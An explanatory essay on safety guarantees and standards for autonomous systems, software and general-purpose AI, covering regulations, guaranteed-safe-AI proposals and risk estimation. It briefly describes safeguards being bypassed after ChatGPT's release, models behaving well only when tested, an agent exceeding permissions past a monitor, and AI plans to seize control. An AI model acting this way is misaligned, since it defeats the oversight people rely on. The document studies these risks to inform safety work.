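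Trials on real machines have provided some evidence that monitors work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to capture space debris, including limits on where and how hard it may grip. Monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced, though this is a weaker test than detecting unexpected faults because the researchers knew what to look for. Tests on the physical arm also revealed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

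### A safety net over a whole table

A simple guard can decide whether a network has given the right advice in every situation only if someone has already written down all the right advice. Such a record exists for the simplified collision avoidance systems that Christensen and colleagues studied. Their safety net is a smaller table of corrections, which the system checks before using the network.

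The researchers chose the best of five training runs for each network. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), about a million bytes each.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network's advice correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

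Both systems would fit on a recent flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory, while the original tables need at least 4,096. On a desktop computer, they produced advice in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the aircraft needs it once a second. Most of the vertical system's size comes from storing the corrections inefficiently. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the system to about 20 MiB.

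The guarantee covers only the listed situations, and the horizontal table has just 32 distances between zero and 56,000 feet. Between entries, the system uses the nearest one, whereas the original systems blend neighbouring entries. A 2021 study by another group checked whole regions between the points, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. The simplified systems also omit much of the real problem. The horizontal one assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full system would have about 10,000 times as many situations for each network.

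The method would produce correct advice even if the network were always wrong, but the correction table would then be as large as the original. The safety net is a way to compress a table safely. It does not work for camera images, because nobody has a table of every possible image and its correct label.

### What the rules require

Aviation authorities have done the most to adapt an existing approval process. EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, gives guidance on networks that assist people or work with them in a team. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down through requirements and design and back up through tests. EASA extends the V to a W by adding stages for managing data, training the network and verifying what it has learned.

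Christensen and colleagues explain three of the guidance's objectives. Developers have to give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on the inputs they used to develop it. They then have to verify the trained network against its requirements, and again in the form that will run on the aircraft, which should catch differences between chips. EASA acknowledges that theoretical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. The safety net avoids this problem because the developers have checked every listed input, so no inputs are new.

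In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI, the first step towards turning this guidance into rules. It was also consulting on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which would extend the guidance beyond machine learning. The industry standard meant to support approval, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, sets out a development process for learned components. It was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year.

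Carmakers already have published standards. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by a low sun. Developers look for situations in which the system would be dangerous, reduce the danger, and test for situations they have not thought of. The standard sets no figure for acceptable remaining risk, so developers must choose their own and show that the system meets it. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies the approaches of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to learned components. It covers how developers choose and check data, and requires an argument that the component is safe enough.

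UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles whose drafting Koopman led, was first published in 2020. It requires companies to make a safety case and lists many hazards and mistakes that the case must address. It also requires independent assessment and calls for companies to keep checking the case against measurements from vehicles in use. It does not set a maximum acceptable crash rate. Compliance is voluntary, and the US government does not generally require driving software to be approved before it goes on the road, though some states require permits.

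The EU AI Act imposes legal duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, technical documentation, and suitable accuracy and robustness. Levy and Perl point out that its articles on risk management and robustness do not specify what form the evidence must take. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to fill in the detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The bodies fell behind schedule, which was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from December 2027 to uses such as the safety controls of water and electricity networks, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft remain mainly under their own laws, which the EU is to adapt to the Act's requirements.

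| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Number, process or argument? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 02 | Guidance; formal specifications proposed | Process, with numerical limits that the developer proposes |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Process |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Process, with a risk criterion that the developer chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published as a preliminary specification | Process and argument |
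| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Argument |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties postponed and standards unfinished | Process |

None of these rules sets a maximum failure probability for a learned component. Levy and Perl regard this as the main gap in AI regulation and want public debate about what the limits should be. They have a good case, since a developer that chooses its own criterion can choose one its product already meets. But a limit is useful only if tests or experience can show that a product has exceeded it. If a regulator limited injury crashes per million miles, a fleet the size of Waymo's could drive enough to reveal a violation within a month. If the regulator required a camera network to fail less than once in a billion hours, no feasible amount of testing could show whether the network met that requirement.

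## Can a general-purpose AI system be given a calculated safety guarantee?

A robotaxi has one task and a stated operational design domain, so researchers can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. A general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model, writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs for anyone who asks. Nobody can list all the conditions in which it will be used, and some users will try to make it cause harm. Its failure rate in tests is therefore a poor guide to its failure rate in use.

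*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes deriving a quantitative safety guarantee from a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings. It argues that some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as aircraft and nuclear plants, so they should meet safety standards at least as strict. Testing alone cannot show that they do. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. The paper concludes that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, and that the strongest kind comes from a model of the system's surroundings.

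### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The steering network that kept a car within its lane is a small example. The world model was the rule for how far the network and the wind could move the car, the specification was the 1-metre limit, and the verifier was the tool that bounded the network's commands.

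Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
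| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that keeps changing its inputs to provoke a failure | 10: a sound limit on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Proving properties of a whole neural network is feasible only for small networks, but the verifier can check each output instead. For example, a language model might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the grid's computers would carry it out only after the verifier approved it, so nobody would need to understand how the model produced the schedule.

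The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps if the model is right. Then

P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million, the system is safe for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.9%, but for a million steps the guarantee falls to 37%. Butler and Finelli used the same formula for software failures, and ε is as hard to measure as their p. By the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a million takes 3 million steps without a wrong prediction by the model.

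The calculation therefore still depends on testing, but engineers now test the model of the grid instead of the AI system. This is an advantage if one model can serve many AI systems, but a smaller one if each new system operates the grid in ways nobody has observed before.

### A DNA synthesiser

Laboratories use DNA synthesisers to make genetic material to order, and a customer could order part of a dangerous virus. Suppose a synthesiser's manufacturer wants to prove that the machine never makes any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. A short program could compare each order with the list and refuse any match. Its proof would resemble the one for binary search, with the loop invariant that no part of the order checked so far matches a listed sequence. The proof would cover every possible order, including any that an AI system had designed to get past the check.

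The proof assumes that the synthesiser makes exactly what the program commands and that nobody can bypass the program. It also assumes that the list is complete. If one in 100 dangerous orders is for a sequence missing from the list, the machine will fail on at least one dangerous order in 100, however good the proof is. Biologists have to estimate that proportion, and it may rise as people learn to design new sequences.

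Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a much more ambitious version, in which an AI system would verify for any sequence, listed or not, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The world model would then have to describe how molecular structures cause disease.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, had made a stronger claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI system more capable than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

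Some proponents of provably safe AI want every powerful program to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and want chips that run only programs with such a proof. DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar restrictions. Because neural networks are too messy to verify, AI would mostly be used to discover useful algorithms, which other AI tools would rewrite as ordinary code. Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy example in which a tool turned a network that adds numbers into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm was correct for all numbers, including those outside the training data. Language models do many things for which nobody knows an equivalent program of this kind.

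"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that controlling AGI requires provable safety. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states. The paper reasons that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

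The reasoning is sound for a computer that the axioms describe completely. But a proof can exist that no one is able to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. The theorem also applies only to what the axioms describe, and most of the harm people fear from AI would happen outside the computer.

Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on the checker, writing that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. In the summer of 2026, however, a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an independently written checker. They could reply that a checker can be tiny, and they cite one of 300 lines. That makes the danger much smaller, but a small remaining bug would still matter against an adversary cleverer than its designers.

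### Objections to the world model

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most important threats occur in the physical world. His example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal flaws, but nobody proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

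Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Google's researchers needed 1,400 terabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would take more than a billion terabytes.

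*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same objection and estimates the missing knowledge at "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

A reader replied to Dickson's essay that the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can make certain pathogens, and that answering these doesn't require simulating a body. This is right when the synthesiser is checked against a list of pathogens. But the 2024 paper also includes a version that would limit the risk from any sequence, and Dickson is right that this would require simulating a body.

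Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. They answer Goertzel's point by arguing that current physics is accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can forbid a system from leaving those conditions. They concede that even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

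A world model can also allow for a set of possible human actions instead of predicting everything exactly. The proof must then show that the system is safe for all of them, as the lane-keeping proof did for every wind up to a limit. This makes the proof more trustworthy but often impossible to complete. For example, if the model allows people to do anything with a chatbot's answer, almost no useful answer can be proved safe.

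Their boldest reply is that an AI system would need to predict the world well to carry out a complicated plan to seize control, so if such systems can exist, sufficiently accurate world models can too. But a plan needs accurate predictions only about the events it depends on, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm. The AI system's knowledge might also be in a form people cannot audit. A more convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

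### Objections to the specification

Someone still has to define harm, which has disputed borderline cases. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a model of what each reader will do with the advice, and a rule that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so even a perfect test of whether a picture is real would not identify misinformation.

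Developers could specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of complaints. But a system that strongly optimizes for fewer complaints may learn to discourage people from complaining. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification for a capable system may therefore have to be very accurate.

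They reply that almost every approach to AI safety needs a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI can help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. As the steering example showed, specifying a whole machine can also be easier than specifying its parts. They recommend starting with tasks that need no general definition of harm, such as building computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in an approved place.

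### Timing and inspection

Tegmark and Omohundro expected program proofs to take far less effort with AI, and the verification of Signal's code and of 123 open-source libraries in 2026 largely supports this. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with models and specifications before the danger arrived. The recent projects give little evidence against his view, because they dealt with software, whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly, and DeepMind's researchers still spent most of their effort on specifications.

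Dickson's last objection is that a buyer who checks a proof about a synthesiser still has to know that the physical machine matches the design in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot see the computer it runs on. He concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-detecting chips that erase their keys when someone opens them. These would reduce the problem, but engineers would then have to establish that the sensors detect every kind of tampering.

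### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis by Nora Ammann, describes the original aim as using frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

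ARIA has since changed the programme twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records Dalrymple's explanation that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work to software tools for writing and checking models and proofs.

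The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

By December 2026, ARIA was providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its reported results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Another, at the University of Oxford (2025), set out to give quantitative guarantees for AI that manages business processes,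 using probabilistic models and the verification tool PRISM. ARIA has not announced that any general-purpose AI system in real use has the kind of guarantee it first proposed.

The change of plan doesn't refute the 2024 proposal. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to use proofs because the world model for a piece of software can be a description of a processor. But the change also means the programme will provide less evidence about the hardest premise, that anyone can model the physical and social world well enough.

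### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Other researchers try to calculate how often a model will misbehave without a formal proof. If a language model produces a certain dangerous output once in a billion prompts and answers a billion prompts a day, the output will appear about once a day, but a tester who tries a million prompts will almost certainly miss it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, defines the problem as estimating the probability that a model's output passes a yes-or-no test when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution. If that probability is far below 1/n, n random samples nearly always give an estimate of zero, so sampling cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The experiments used small language models and a simple kind of output, a single token (a word or part of a word).

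One method, importance sampling, deliberately looks for inputs that cause the output and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model produces the output only when a prompt contains two particular rare words, each of which appears independently in one prompt in 10,000. The true probability is 10⁻⁸. The tester generates prompts in which each word appears half the time, so a quarter of them contain both words. In ordinary use, prompts with both words are less common by a factor of 0.0001/0.5 for each word, so each success counts as only (0.0002)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate is

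0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸

A few hundred prompts are enough. But if the search misses a third word that causes the same output, the estimate will probably be too low.

The second method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the output. It can allow for causes nobody has found, but like the calculation for beams, it depends on the shape of a curve where there are no measurements. In the experiments, importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than plain sampling.

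*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tests a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. The tester keeps the inputs that come closest to causing the output, generates new inputs that come at least as close, and repeats. If one input in ten passes each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. The tester can estimate each fraction from a modest sample. The paper targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It also proposes a way to score these estimates, because underestimates can hide a real danger and overestimates waste auditors' time.

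These methods give a number in the range that safety engineers want, but only for the stated distribution of inputs. People who are trying to misuse a model do not choose prompts at random, and when they find one that works, they may use it thousands of times. The methods also need an exact test, such as whether the next token is a particular word, and there is no exact test for whether a long answer would help someone commit a crime.

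### Risk assessment without failure records

Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use, can include human and social causes that no proof covers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a version for AI. Assessors systematically sample possible hazards, trace the causal chains from each one to harm, and record their uncertainty and reasoning in a workbook.

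Suppose an AI agent works on a company's computers. Assessors estimate that it tries to exceed its permissions in one task in 1,000, that an automatic monitor misses one such attempt in 10, and that one missed attempt in 10 does serious damage. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of one serious incident in 100,000 tasks.

Tests can supply the first figure if the agent behaves the same way in use as in testing, and staged attacks can supply the second. The third rests mainly on judgement, because companies have few records of similar incidents. Unlike a pump, a new AI model has no failure record, and an older model's record may not apply to it. If all three estimates are ten times too low, the true rate is one serious incident in 100 tasks. The Lewis review criticised the *Reactor Safety Study* for understating uncertainty, even though that study had much better data.

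The monitor may also fail for the same reason as the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several AI models to detect malicious inputs, provided they fail independently. Models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### What developers and regulators publish

Developers of frontier models mostly describe risk in words. In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment (the model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend) as "low". A reader cannot tell whether this means one chance in 100 or one in a million, and another company could use the same word for a very different risk. But a precise figure with no data behind it would be more misleading than the word.

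In the same month, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before they continue frontier training runs. A safety case may include a calculated probability but doesn't have to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases for frontier AI, cites a template for an "inability" argument, in which the developer argues from test results that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work.

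No developer or regulator appears to have set a maximum failure probability for a general-purpose model. The EU AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both contain numerical thresholds, but neither limits the probability of a catastrophic incident. The EU act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The California law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

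Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose such limits through public deliberation, with lower permitted frequencies for worse events. Suppose a regulator allowed one catastrophe in 10,000 years from all general-purpose models together and divided this equally among ten models, as aviation authorities divided their allowance among 100 failure conditions. Each model would then be allowed at most one catastrophe in 100,000 years. By the zero-failure rule, three years of use without a catastrophe supports a claim that a model causes no more than one a year.

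## Why have reliability standards for software developed more slowly?

Safety rules came faster for software in some industries than they did for steam boilers. High-pressure boilers were exploding before 1810, but the US Congress did not limit their pressure until 1852. Aviation had guidance on software within about a decade of software's arrival in civil aircraft. The table gives a well-known early case of harm in each field, though not necessarily the first.

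| Field | Early serious harm | First general rule or standard | First calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Explosions before 1810 | 1838, US steamboat inspections | 1852, US steamboats only |
| Aircraft software | 1993, two deaths at Warsaw | 1982, DO-178 | None for the program |
| Medical software | 1985–87, Therac-25 overdoses | 1996, US design rules for medical devices | None for the program |
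| Car software | 2007, a fatal crash with a disputed cause | 2011, ISO 26262 (voluntary) | None for the program |
| Software in general | 1988, the Morris worm | 2024, EU Cyber Resilience Act | None |

At Warsaw, an Airbus A320's computers delayed reverse thrust because the wheels had not yet met the programmed conditions for being on the ground. In the 2007 case, a jury blamed Toyota's throttle software, but Toyota disputed the finding. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers.

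Software therefore lags in two ways. Hardly any authority sets a failure rate for a program, although British nuclear regulators come close by setting one for a whole protection system. Most software outside the safety-critical industries also had no binding standard until recently. The technical explanations mostly concern why failure rates for programs are not calculated, while the legal and economic ones mostly concern why binding standards covered so little software.

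### Leveson's comparison with steam engines

Leveson drew the best-known parallel in her 1992 essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. Computers improved faster than methods of writing software, just as steam engines had improved faster than engineers' understanding of boilers. Boiler makers added safety valves, and lead plugs designed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions became more frequent. Engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and they wrongly assumed that owners and attendants would be careful. After an explosion, people usually blamed the attendant and rarely the designer.

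She concluded that software engineers should spend less effort inventing methods and more finding out which ones work. She asked, for example, whether formal methods reduce errors and whether they make programs safer. Researchers still have little evidence on either question, so her advice remains sound.

The comparison between boilers and software is weaker as an argument for calculated standards. Once engineers had measured the strength of plates and seams, one formula covered every cylindrical boiler, but programs share no measurable quantity like stress. Leveson also did not want a failure rate for software. She criticised integrity levels as reliability levels under another name, because a reliable system can still be dangerous.

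### Discontinuity

The computer scientist David Parnas gave a more fundamental reason why software reliability is hard to calculate in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had just resigned from a panel advising on the US missile defence programme known as Star Wars. He pointed out that traditional engineering relies on continuous functions, in which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Raising the pressure in a boiler by 1%, for example, raises the stress in its plates by 1%. A boiler that holds at 150 psi will also hold at 149, and thicker plates add a safety margin.

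Programs do not behave this way. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2,147,483,646 gives the right answer, but adding 1 to the next number gives −2,147,483,648. A test with the first number would not reveal the error. Software also has no general equivalent of a thicker plate. A programmer can allow spare memory or processing time, but that only prevents the program from running out of them.

Computer chips are discontinuous too, but they are much more reliable than software. Parnas explained that engineers build them from many copies of small circuits and can test each circuit completely. For example, a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers can consist of 64 copies of a three-input circuit, which has only eight input combinations. Software rarely has this repetition.

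Some physical parts also fail suddenly. A column under increasing load may hardly move until it buckles, but engineers can calculate the load at which it buckles. A large program may have millions of conditions in its code, and its behaviour can change abruptly at each one.

Discontinuity convincingly explains the lack of safety margins, but it doesn't rule out every kind of standard. Parnas reported that many researchers believed mathematical logic could do for software what continuous mathematics does for other engineering. He wrote that practice had not yet confirmed this, and that engineers were far from being able to handle even small systems. Engineers have since verified some substantial systems, including the seL4 kernel and the core of Signal. Statistical testing also works on discontinuous programs if the test inputs match real use. A regulator could therefore set a modest limit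 on the failure rate, such as 1 in 1,000 demands, for many programs that currently have no limit.

The size of the technical problem also depends on what engineers decide to build. Leveson compared two computerised nuclear reactor shutdown systems. Ontario Hydro's had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which its engineers could examine with both formal and informal methods. Sizewell B's system had 100,000 lines and ran on 300 to 400 microprocessors, and she thought such methods could not handle it at the time.

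### Design faults and new designs

Reliability theory covers random failures, not the design faults that cause software to fail. Littlewood observed that the theory had been so successful with hardware that design faults now mattered more there too. No formula gives the probability that a bridge designer will use the wrong weight in the calculations, as the designers of the Quebec Bridge did. Older engineering disciplines never had a theory of design faults for software engineers to borrow.

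Researchers have tried to calculate a program's failure rate from those of its modules, much as a fault tree combines the failure rates of pumps and valves. Suppose one module runs 90% of the time and fails once in 10,000 hours of its own running, and another runs the other 10% and fails once in 1,000 hours. The program's failure rate is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019 per hour

or about once in 5,300 hours, if passing control between the modules causes no failures of its own. The calculation is simple, but it requires a failure record for each module in similar use.

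Such records were scarce in 1996 partly because, according to Littlewood, programmers seldom reused old designs. Engineers also used software for tasks that older technology could not do, such as flying an aircraft that would be unstable without a computer. Reuse is now common, and many programs include dozens of open-source libraries, so novelty is a weaker explanation than it was. But the libraries change often, and each new program uses them differently. The National Research Council noted that evidence about one software system therefore rarely applies to another.

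### Failure records, licences and insurance

Nuclear plants pool their records of pump failures, but no agency collects software failures across industries, partly because the harm is scattered. *A Fire Code for Software?* (Jones, 2018), a mailing-list message, mentions a possible estimate by Thomas of 200 people killed or permanently injured each year. The figure is second-hand and comes without a method. Jones adds that such casualties go unnoticed unless they all happen at once. The history of boiler regulation fits this explanation, since Congress acted in 1838 after a single explosion killed about 150 people.

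Some critics blame the profession. Parnas wrote in 1985 that most programmers could not use even the limited mathematical tools they had. In *Software Engineering—Missing in Action* (2011), he still argued that researchers and practitioners had failed to create a proper engineering discipline for software-intensive systems. Leveson noted that many US government standards required a licensed engineer on critical projects, but that no similar requirement covered the software engineers working on them.

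American licensing bodies introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Licensing might have raised standards of practice, but its absence is unlikely to be the main reason reliability standards for software developed more slowly. Massachusetts was already writing its boiler rules in 1907, when Wyoming became the first state to license engineers. A licensed software engineer would also need an accepted calculation to check, which most programs lack.

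Insurance is a better candidate because insurers had a financial reason to inspect boilers and record explosions. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 boilers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year. It expects about ten explosions a year and will nearly always see between one and twenty. Now suppose it covers 10,000 companies that all run one program, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fault stops it everywhere. The average loss is the same, but the insurer will probably pay nothing for centuries and then face 10,000 claims at once.

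In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day, a common-cause failure on a large scale. An insurer cannot set a reliable premium for such events from a few years of claims, and old claims are weak evidence about a program that has changed since. Insurers ask customers about security measures, such as whether staff need more than a password to log in, but these questions don't measure how often the software fails.

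### What Therac-25 changed

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine whose designers relied on software checks instead of the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines. It gave patients massive radiation overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died as a result. Leveson counted seven accidents in her 1992 essay, but her fuller 1993 investigation with Clark Turner counted six.

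One of the faults was an overflow. While setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a number stored in a single byte. It checked the position of the equipment that shaped the beam only when this number was not zero. A byte cannot hold more than 255, so every 256th addition returned the number to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on at full power with nothing in place to spread it.

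According to Leveson and Turner, the manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine estimated in a 1983 fault tree that the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy was 1 in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure. A regulator that required a calculated probability without checking the evidence behind it might have approved the machine.

After the accidents, the manufacturer fitted hardware safety devices. In 1990 the US Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving medical devices, and in 1996 the Food and Drug Administration required manufacturers to validate the designs of their devices, including software. It is hard to say how much the Therac-25 contributed to either change, because officials already had other reasons to worry about under-reporting and software.

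Neither change set a maximum failure rate for medical software, and similar accidents still happened. In 2000 and 2001, radiotherapy planning software in Panama calculated the wrong treatment times when staff entered the shape of protective blocks in an unexpected way, and 28 patients received overdoses. The Therac-25 became a famous teaching example, but it did not give engineers a way to calculate the probability of another accident.

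### Licence terms and hidden quality

Most manufacturers give some warranty, while software companies have usually disclaimed responsibility. In 2007 the National Research Council found that Apple and Adobe supplied software "as is" and that Google offered "no warranties whatsoever". Microsoft promised only that for 90 days its software would work substantially as its documentation described.

American law makes such terms more effective. Under the economic loss rule, which most states apply in some form, a buyer whose only loss from a defective product is financial generally cannot sue its maker for negligence and has to rely on the contract. If a program error costs a company $2 million and the contract limits damages to the $500 the company paid for the program, the company will usually bear most of the loss. The software maker then has little financial reason to prevent such errors.

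Buyers might still pay more for reliable software if they could recognise it. Littlewood suggested that companies might gain an advantage by demonstrating even modest reliability, as Japanese electronics makers had. This has happened where failures are easy to see. Cloud computing companies, for example, often promise 99.99% availability, which allows about four minutes of downtime a month, and give refunds if they fall short. Competition does much less to prevent rare errors that corrupt data, because buyers cannot see them.

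These arguments explain why ordinary software has had so few standards, but they apply much less to cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a licence term generally cannot prevent an injured person from suing. Patients and families sued over the Therac-25 and reached settlements. Manufacturers in these industries have long had to pay for injuries, but nobody has developed a calculated standard for their software.

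### The new European rules as a test

If weak liability is an important cause, stronger liability should lead companies to produce more evidence. The EU has begun to test this with its new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, as corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*.

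According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive treats software as a product however the company supplies it, including over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product may be liable for it. A company can also be liable for a defect caused by an update or by its failure to provide a necessary safety update. It cannot reduce its liability by showing that a hacker exploited a weakness in the software.

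Claimants do not have to prove negligence but, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, they still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult for someone who cannot see the code, so courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. In Germany, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts can also order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence. An independent expert can examine secret material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it.

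EU countries are writing the new Product Liability Directive into national law at different speeds. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published Irish draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The old rules will still cover products already on the market, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that both sets of rules will operate for about ten years.

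It is too early to see any effect of the Directive on accidents, but lawyers are already changing their advice. Reed Smith tells companies to find their records of design, testing and updates, and to work out how quickly they could explain them to a court. More companies may therefore keep the kind of evidence that safety-critical industries already require. But the Directive's test is whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a court can apply that test without a failure rate.

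The Directive also leaves out much of the damage software causes. Only individuals can claim, so an airline that loses money because of a faulty update cannot use it. In most countries, though not in Finland, a company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A software company might argue that no feasible test would have found a rare bug, and the claimant might reply that a proof would have.

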